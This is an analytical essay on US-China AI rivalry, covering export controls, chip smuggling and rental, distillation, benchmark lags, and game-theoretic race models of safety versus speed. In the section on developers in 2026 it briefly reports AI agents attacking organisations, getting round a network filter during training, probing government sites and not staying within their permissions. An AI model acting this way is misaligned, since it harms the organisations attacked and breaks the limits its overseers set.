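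Rivals can reach agreements even when one is ahead, as the United States is in AI, although equality helps. The superpowers were roughly equal when they signed SALT I, but when they signed the test ban in 1963, the Americans had about 28,000 warheads to the Soviets' 4,000. In 1922 Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's in return for the promise about Pacific bases, and because it would have lost a building contest. Its departure in 1936 suggests that a country may sign a treaty that keeps it in second place and later find that position unacceptable. A rule that humans must approve major attacks avoids this problem because it sets no ratio, which may be one reason Trump and Xi could endorse it while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

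## Whether export controls lengthen the American lead

If export controls barely slow Chinese developers, the United States gains little extra time for testing, and threatening to cut off China's chips gives it little leverage. The critics' case against decoupling also depends on the controls having some effect, since Beijing has little reason to fear falling behind permanently if its developers are catching up anyway.

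Almost all the public evidence is about general AI models rather than military AI. At least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). They presumably can't get anything as good in China, but outsiders don't know how many of the chips they have obtained.

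### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

An AI developer uses its chips to train new models, to run experiments on how to train them, and to serve customers. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for training, 40,000 for experiments and 30,000 for customers. With only 50,000 chips, it could still train the same model in the same time, but it would have 20,000 left for work that used to occupy 70,000. It would have to test fewer ideas, which would make its next model worse, or turn customers away, which would leave less money for the model after that. So a shortage may take a year or more to show up in a developer's best model. A ban on new sales also leaves developers with the chips they already have, which keep working for years.

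The cost in months depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose that each year better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third. Two developers use the same methods, but the leader has r times as much computing power. If neither adds chips, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

t = log r / log 3 years.

A follower with half the leader's computing power would be about seven and a half months behind, and one with a tenth would be just over two years behind. If the leader and follower also tripled their computing power every year, the 3 in the formula would become a 9, and the delays would shrink to about four months and about a year. In either case, the lag stays the same as long as the follower has the same fraction of the leader's computing power. For the American lead to keep growing, China's share of computing power has to keep falling,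 or Chinese developers have to lose access to American methods.

### Ways round the limit

Chinese developers have several ways to ease the shortage. The evidence for them ranges from published technical details to accusations that no court has tested.

In the most prominent smuggling case, the US Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty, according to the Straits Times. The $160 million worth of chips that prosecutors said they had stopped in December 2025 would be about 5,000 processors at roughly $30,000 each. That is more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, but far too few to make up for a national shortage. Prosecutors can only count the shipments they find, however.

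Renting chips abroad probably mattered more. ChinaTalk estimates that China rented two-fifths of its AI compute from abroad. After the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government has rejected the allegation and Moonshot has not answered it. But most renting was legal until November 2026, and ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't depend on anyone having broken the law. Measurements from before that November were made when China had trouble buying the best chips but could still use them.

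Distillation is another way around a chip limit. A developer that copies a stronger model's answers can skip many of the experiments that were needed to make that model answer well. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American security agencies said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models this way. Washington has accused half a dozen companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, but Beijing calls the accusations unfounded. Chip controls don't stop distillation, so American developers have to prevent it themselves by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the steps of a model's reasoning.

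DeepSeek is the best-known case of more efficient training. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek built V3 and R1, the reasoning model that upset stock markets in January 2025, on Nvidia's H800 chip. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success was due partly to the gap in the first controls and partly to its engineers.

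Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest that efficient training can make up for a large gap in computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many to train GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. GPT-5 scored only two points higher on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and Moonshot may have had help from distillation, but even a large error in the estimate would leave a big difference in computation.

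The same data are weak evidence that chips are scarce. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot used less than twice as many thirteen months later. Most of the leading Chinese open models in between fall in the same narrow range, although Alibaba may have used several times more for Qwen3-Max. Developers short of chips would produce this pattern, but so would developers who wanted cheap models. OpenAI, which wasn't short of chips, used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for an open-weight model in August 2025.

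Efficiency also helps developers serve customers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But price is only a rough guide to how many chips a model needs, because Chinese developers are in a price war.

### Chinese chips and the unsold H200s

The last way around the export controls is to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend processors and rewriting its software to run on Huawei's programming tools instead of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

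Public estimates of Chinese chip output differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Kessler had some incentive to give a low number, since it made his agency's controls look effective, and Huawei may have missed its target.

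Even 600,000 Huawei Ascend chips would fall well short of what Chinese companies seem to want, since they have reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. If the H200 is about twice as good as Huawei's chips, as Graylin estimates, 600,000 Ascends would match 300,000 H200s, or about 15 per cent of those orders. Other Chinese chipmakers would have to supply more than five times as much computing power as Huawei to make up the rest. The orders may overstate demand, because buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, but domestic supply would be adequate only if the overstatement were enormous.

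Yet the H200 sales had not gone through by late February 2026. Chinese companies probably still lacked enough chips at home, since they had ordered so many from Nvidia while also renting them abroad. That makes it unlikely that the sales stalled because China could manage without the chips, although The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, credits recent Chinese progress partly to researchers' skill at fitting models to domestic hardware.

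Official discouragement fits the evidence better, since Beijing has been reluctant to approve H200 purchases. Triolo's explanation, that Washington attached too many conditions, could also account for some of the missing sales.

If Beijing turns away chips that Washington is willing to sell, part of the shortage is China's own choice, which makes it harder to attribute China's lag to American controls. But Beijing might never have made that choice if Washington hadn't shown that it could cut off supply.

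### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the American lead in months come from Epoch AI, CAISI and CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. CAISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, first DeepSeek's V4 Pro and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The British institute tested the same two models, but only on hacking tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and also covers only hacking.

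| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
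| UK AISI | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's four-month figure is less precise than it sounds. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date at which the world's best model was not significantly better. It refitted its index many times on randomly resampled test scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits, even if its actual score was lower. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

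Converting months into index points supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so four months of progress is worth about five points. But the average gap Epoch measured between January and May was eight points, which is more than six months of progress at that pace. The earlier three-month estimate came with a gap of about seven points. The apparent widening from three months to four is therefore about one point, and Epoch's range for the newer gap is 7 to 11 points.

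The lag of open-weight models is an imperfect measure of China's lag, because some open models are American, including Meta's Llama series, and some Chinese models are closed. In the spring of 2026 this made little difference, because the best Chinese model on Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was open. It could make a large difference if Beijing does keep the most capable Chinese models closed, because open models would then fall further behind even if Chinese developers didn't. Epoch says its figure may understate the gap, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks and the leading American companies don't always release their best models.

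CAISI tried to address the tuning problem by choosing its benchmarks in advance and including some that developers couldn't see. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. A faulty setup probably doesn't explain the difference, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of the public benchmarks.

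To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability that the model solves the task at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

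That is a much bigger difference than newspaper reports of near parity suggest. Stanford's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier that year. But the gap shrinks when both models score near the top of a test. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100, which on its own would suggest that the controls had failed. When the task was to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

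Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's widely used index in July 2026, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. It was also worse at hacking than its overall rank suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tests of breaking into browser software, while the American models succeeded in about half. But it beat GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, on both evaluations.

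By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model 65, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but it doesn't explain how it made the estimate. The American lead in general ability now seems to be about six to eight months, and the figures don't show it steadily growing or shrinking.

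### What would have happened without controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how good Chinese models would be without them. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first broad chip controls, so it can't show what the lag was before them. The lag has also ranged from 4 to 14 months while controls were in force throughout, so something else must affect it too, even if only the timing of releases.

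Other countries are a poor guide to what Chinese companies would do with unlimited chips. Mistral, the leading French developer, can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, and its models have generally ranked below the best Chinese ones. So access to chips isn't enough to reach the frontier. But France doesn't have China's engineers or state funding.

Jin and colleagues tested whether American policy changed programmers' behaviour on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They counted how often users "forked" a project, meaning copied it into their own accounts, in the weeks around the August 2022 American law subsidising chipmaking and the rounds of chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among users they associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated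 with the United States. They also compared these projects with unrelated ones to account for general changes in Chinese and American activity on GitHub.

The study can't separate the effect of the controls from growth that would have happened anyway, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last round of controls in the study, and many programmers would have copied it regardless of the controls. The week before the October 2022 controls was a national holiday in China, which would make the weeks after it look busier, although the comparison with unrelated projects should remove some of that effect. Jin and colleagues also inferred each user's country from the time of day, counting all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the Chinese group probably includes Europe's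 working day and New York's morning.

They also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers on efficient AI, relative to American researchers, after the 2022 controls. But they compared numbers of papers instead of shares, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly in almost every area. Copying code and writing papers also show interest in open models rather than the quality of those models, so both could rise whether the American lead was growing or shrinking.

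Both sides can fit the same facts to their argument because there is little evidence of how long the American lead would have been without export controls. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, for example, the controls may have lengthened the lead from five months, or they may have shortened it from eight by giving Chinese developers more reason to learn to do without plentiful chips. No existing measurement rules out either possibility.

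DeepSeek's success divides people in the same way. Lea thinks Chinese gains raise questions about whether the restrictions are useful, while Amodei took the company's success in 2025 as a reason to keep them. Critics see smuggling as a sign that chips get past the controls, and supporters see it as a sign that Chinese buyers can't find anything as good at home. The supporters seem right about that, since people don't usually risk prison for something they can buy legally nearby. But this doesn't show that the controls keep many chips out.

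Some Americans doubt their country's lead even when measurements show it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that many people are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek. She notes that tests have kept showing China months behind, while commentators have kept saying that it is catching up. They suspect that benchmarks miss some hidden Chinese advantage, or they count Chinese strengths that have little to do with frontier models. Better measurements may do little to persuade people who reason this way.

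The remote-access rule of November 2026 could provide the best evidence so far, because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Those that depended on rented Nvidia chips should fall further behind than those that already used Huawei's. There are early signs of an effect. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and data centres in Asia reportedly have spare capacity. But the reports appeared within two weeks of the rule, and existing contracts don't need a licence until February 2027. Operators may have cut off Chinese customers early, or Zhipu may have been late for other reasons.

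American companies also strengthened their defences against distillation that autumn, so a wider gap in 2027 could come from either change. The effects should differ somewhat, because a chip shortage would hurt the developers that had rented the most, whereas losing American models' answers to copy would also hurt DeepSeek, whatever chips it used. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need to know how much each company had rented and distilled, which the companies have good reason not to disclose.

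## Whether a longer lead buys more safety

American developers are probably six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and nobody knows how much of that lead comes from export controls. If the controls account for three months, American developers could use that time to test their AI systems or to get further ahead. Supporters of decoupling expect at least some of it to go into testing. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice since 2013, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work, so the mathematical models can now be compared with what developers do.

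### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. If a team wins, its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

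A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two developers that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. The lead has the same units as safety, so a lead of 1 would pay for full precautions. If full precautions delayed a developer by 20 months, D = 0.2 would be a lead of four months. The follower compares two options:

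- If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower gets s(1 − e).
- If it wants to overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − D, because it starts D behind. It then wins and gets about s − D.

The follower stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader gains nothing by being less safe than D/e allows, so it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D is larger than e.

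With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the follower gets 0.2 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would overtake, because it would get 0.4 by overtaking and 0.3 by staying behind.

Suppose decoupling lengthens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.6. Safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If enmity instead rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3. Separation helps only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity. Here the lead grows by half, so the gain disappears once enmity reaches 0.75.

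Decoupling could plausibly raise enmity, because Chinese companies benefit much less from American success if they can't rent American chips or use American models. The enmity that matters in the formula is the follower's, here China's. How careful American developers can be therefore depends partly on how much Chinese leaders fear an American win, which gives Washington a reason to reassure them even if it thinks their fears are unfounded.

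Under the formula, Amodei's claim that American developers can slow down only by the amount of their lead holds when the rival would accept any risk to avoid losing (e = 1). The follower then drops every precaution, so the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety. In the first example, by contrast, the follower spends 0.2 on safety, so the leader can spend 0.4 with a lead of only 0.2.

### How dangerous carelessness is

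Armstrong and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on their assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, instead puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers.

Suppose that skipping every precaution carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, and that the risk falls in proportion to the precautions taken. D is still 0.2 and e is still 0.5. If the leader takes 0.4 of full precautions, the risk is 9 per cent, and the follower's payoff from staying behind is 0.91 × 0.5, or about 0.46. The follower does better by cutting its precautions to 0.2 and overtaking, which raises the risk to 12 per cent but gives it a payoff of 0.88. The leader is safe from overtaking only when the follower has no precautions left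 to cut, which happens when the leader's own precautions are down to 0.2, equal to its lead. The risk of disaster is then 12 per cent.

A lead of 0.3 would cut the risk to 10.5 per cent at any level of enmity that isn't close to zero. So if carelessness is only moderately dangerous, a longer lead reliably reduces the risk, but not by much. The possibility that separation backfires by raising enmity matters most if a careless developer is very likely to cause a disaster.

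It also matters how bad the competitors think a disaster would be. Armstrong and colleagues assume it would be no worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues allow for a far worse disaster, such as human extinction. In the example with the 15 per cent risk, a follower would let a leader taking 0.4 of full precautions stay ahead if it thought a disaster was about fourteen times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues conclude that if governments fear loss of control enough, each has a selfish reason to stop, even if it doesn't trust the other.

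Another assumption is that whichever country finishes first will gain control over the other. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that AI can give one superpower that kind of control over another. The United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being much stronger than its opponents, and China is far more powerful than either opponent was. If finishing second is tolerable, enmity is lower, and even a short lead allows more caution.

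### Luck and information

In the 2013 model, being slightly ahead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write k for a state's capability minus its safety and set the probability that state 1 beats state 2 at

p = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this formula e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose k is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the earlier formula, D/e. As m approaches zero, cutting corners no longer improves a state's odds of winning, and both states choose full safety.

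Races tend to become more dangerous as the goal gets closer and luck matters less. Until about 1940, American, German and Soviet physicists published important findings on nuclear fission in open journals. Once a bomb looked feasible, the Americans began to conceal their results, and in 1945 they went ahead with the first test even though some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

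The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that information can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
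| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams also take risks if they are closely matched. But the risk can still be higher when each team knows only its own capability. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent in that case and 67 per cent when both capabilities are known.

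Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck can also change whether public knowledge of states' positions in a race is more dangerous than private knowledge. A state competes less if it learns that it is far behind, but cuts corners if it learns that the race is close. In their main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous only when luck matters so little that a state ahead by 0.2 wins more than about 77 per cent of the time. They give the space race as one example of a close public race. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

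If the United States and China are months apart in AI and small advantages are decisive, seeing more of each other's work could make both more reckless. That would weaken the critics' argument that decoupling is dangerous because it lets each country see less of what the other is doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted in 2023 that small advantages were decisive yet, and noted that experts expected human-level AI to take decades. Several leading developers now expect it within a few years, so they may believe, rightly or wrongly, that small advantages are already decisive.

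Information about a rival's progress has a different effect when both sides are trying to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that could both slow down, but each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a model. The longer a firm can keep a new model to itself, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Knowing that a rival is close can make a firm speed up, but neither side can safely slow down without knowing whether the other has. The critics' point about visibility is therefore strongest for countries that already have some agreement to protect.

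### What a follower may do

In the 2013 model the follower never wins, so its own carelessness harms nobody. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, drops this assumption and lets either state deploy a risky technology before it understands the dangers. If the two states are bitter enemies and the follower is fairly capable, the follower deploys early, and catching up lowers the shared risk. If they are less hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and catching up raises the risk.

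Some invented numbers show why. A follower that waits has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If it deploys an immature system now, it has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster and, if it avoids that, a 40 per cent chance of winning. With enmity at 0.2, waiting is worth 0.82 and deploying now is worth 0.70, so it waits. With enmity at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.19 and deploying now is worth 0.37, so it deploys. If it then caught up and had an even chance of winning by waiting, with enmity still at 0.9, waiting would be worth 0.55 and it would have no reason to deploy early.

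People seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experimental game can't show what a government would do with a real AI programme, but the result fits the critics' fear of a country that thinks it is losing its chance.

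Roussel and colleagues find a similar difference between leader and follower. In their model, the pressure to race peaks when the two countries are almost level. When the gap is larger, the leader may find it worth pausing while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. A longer American lead could therefore make American AI safer and Chinese AI more dangerous.

A longer lead would do less for safety if a losing developer could still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk, both sides generally take fewer precautions, because each does all the work of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. AI looks like this kind of race. Chinese developers release models to the public whether or not they are ahead, and a model that helps someone build a bioweapon is dangerous even if an American company has a better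 one.

### Cheaper compute for one side

Export controls lengthen the lead by making computing power scarcer for Chinese developers, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at how the price of compute affects safety. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ),

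where X is the compute it spends on safety, p is its model's performance, and A and α describe how productive safety research is. θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Performance itself rises with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β.

If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the output of either kind of work. When a developer quadruples its spending on both, its odds of avoiding disaster double if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and halve if θ is 2. Among identical developers, more expensive compute makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. So if powerful models are much harder to make safe than weak ones, scarce chips could reduce the danger without giving anyone a lead.

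Jensen and colleagues also model a subsidy that lets one developer buy compute more cheaply than its rival. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the rival can barely compete and the favoured developer can put its cheap compute into safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival also often does harm, although subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious usually helps.

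Jensen and colleagues study subsidies, which differ slightly from export controls because they lower the leader's costs instead of raising the follower's. Still, the United States is far from having an advantage large enough to put a rival practically out of the race. The result about safety-conscious developers is also awkward for supporters of controls if Chinese developers turn out to be nearly as careful as American ones. But Jensen and colleagues do give supporters one good argument for not selling China chips. If safety gets much harder as models improve, cheap compute for the weaker developer brings the two closer together and makes both take less care over safety.

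### Rivals at home

An American developer's nearest rival is usually another American developer. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, the median stay in first place between February 2024 and June 2026 was about seven weeks. This suggests that the gap between American companies is much smaller than the gap between the United States and China. The next company wasn't necessarily seven weeks behind, though, because companies release models at different times and may have better ones they haven't released.

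If full precautions take a year, a seven-week lead over an American rival gives a D of about 0.13, and a seven-month lead over China gives about 0.58. If each rival has its own level of enmity, e, the leader's safety cannot exceed the lowest value of D/e among its rivals. The American rival's enmity may well be lower than China's, because a company that loses to another American company loses customers and investors, not national security. But the American rival still sets the limit unless its enmity is less than about a quarter of China's.

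Adding developers also increases the danger in most of these models. When teams know each other's capabilities, and enmity and μ are both 1, *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 67 per cent risk of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The risk is higher with five because the top two teams are closer in capability on average. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews more recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

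A longer lead over China is therefore little help to a developer deciding whether to test for another month, since it is probably watching a competitor in San Francisco. The lead would help if American companies all slowed down together, either by law or under an agreement that the government allowed. China would then be the nearest rival not bound by the slowdown, and American developers could use the extra months for testing.

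### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy now explicitly ties pausing development to having a lead. The company had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

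This is roughly what the race model predicts, since a developer with a small lead won't accept a delay that lets a rival pass. Anthropic's change also counts against the idea that the American lead over China is enough to produce caution, because American developers were already months ahead of Chinese ones when Anthropic made it.

Both companies did pause some of their work later that year, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

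At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also delayed the main training of its next model.

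In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. News agencies reported different triggers for the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) links it to an agent that got round a network filter during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to incidents over the summer.

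OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

None of these stated reasons concerns a lead over China. The lead didn't grow noticeably between February, when Anthropic weakened its promise, and August, when both companies were pausing work. But by August their own AI systems had attacked other organisations, which gave the companies new reasons to think carelessness was dangerous. In the formal models, such reasons can make a developer more careful even if its lead stays the same.

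The timing may also have helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had serious incidents within weeks of each other, and each could stop some work while its main rival was doing the same. Both had reputations to protect. It is hard to say whether either would have paused as long if the other had been racing ahead. The public record covers only what they said they had stopped, not how much progress they gave up.

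### An extra year or two

The pauses with a known length lasted weeks, far short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The table shows how much of that year or two each lead would cover if only the leader slowed down.

| Lead | Share of one extra year | Share of two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks, over another American developer | 13% | 7% |
| Seven months, over China | 58% | 29% |
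| Ten months, over China | 83% | 42% |

Extending the lead over China by three months would be a real gain, but even ten months wouldn't cover one extra year. Most of the two years would have to come from rivals slowing down too.

The extra time also has to come at the right point. *Against racing to AGI* uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers know how to handle more capable systems than they have built. Much safety research needs access to current models. If researchers need a year to learn how to control a certain kind of AI agent, but the company replaces it with a more capable kind after six months, they get only half the time they need. A developer that used its lead to build the next model sooner would give researchers less time, even though it would still be ahead.

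A lead could also make a country safer by giving it time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI. In its model, the leading country has longer to respond when a rival breaks the deal, because the rival must first catch up. A rival catches up faster if it relies little on what spreads from the leader. If decoupling pushes Chinese developers to rely on their own methods, each month of the American lead may give Washington less time to respond than it does now.

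The leader could also trade away part of its lead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. The leader has a reason to offer this only if the follower is far enough behind. American developers may be far enough ahead to make China such an offer, but the US government would first have to decide which discoveries they could share.

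## Whether separation weakens safety rules inside each country

In the race models, developers choose their own precautions. A government can overrule them, for example by making every company test its AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. But a government that fears a foreign rival may prefer to let its companies hurry. If decoupling adds to that fear, it could weaken safety rules in both countries.

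### Trading rules for speed

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, develops this worry most fully in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In the bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a government gives up safeguards to help its companies get ahead of a rival's, and plans to restore the safeguards once it has won. The rival does the same, so neither gains much of a lead and both face the risks.

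Suppose mandatory testing delays each country's developers by three months and cuts the chance that each country's developers will cause a serious accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If Washington drops the tests, American developers gain three months. If Beijing then drops them too, the gap between the countries returns to its original size, but the chance of an accident in at least one of them has risen from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

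Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if three things are true, and he thinks all three are false. The lead that a government gains has to last, safety rules have to cause enough delay to matter, and being first has to add more security than the missing rules take away.

On the first point, Abiri relies on Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which compares models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. But measured in months, the American lead is short but has stayed at roughly half a year or more. His argument about what deregulation adds to that lead is stronger. Dropping a three-month test gains three months once, and a rival can cancel the gain by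 dropping its own test.

His evidence that rules cause little delay comes mostly from other industries. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set it deadlines and let it charge companies fees. Britain's financial regulator authorised companies 40 per cent faster if they joined its supervised testing scheme. These cases show only that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one. It can still be slower than no review, and even 9.9 months is longer than the American lead over China.

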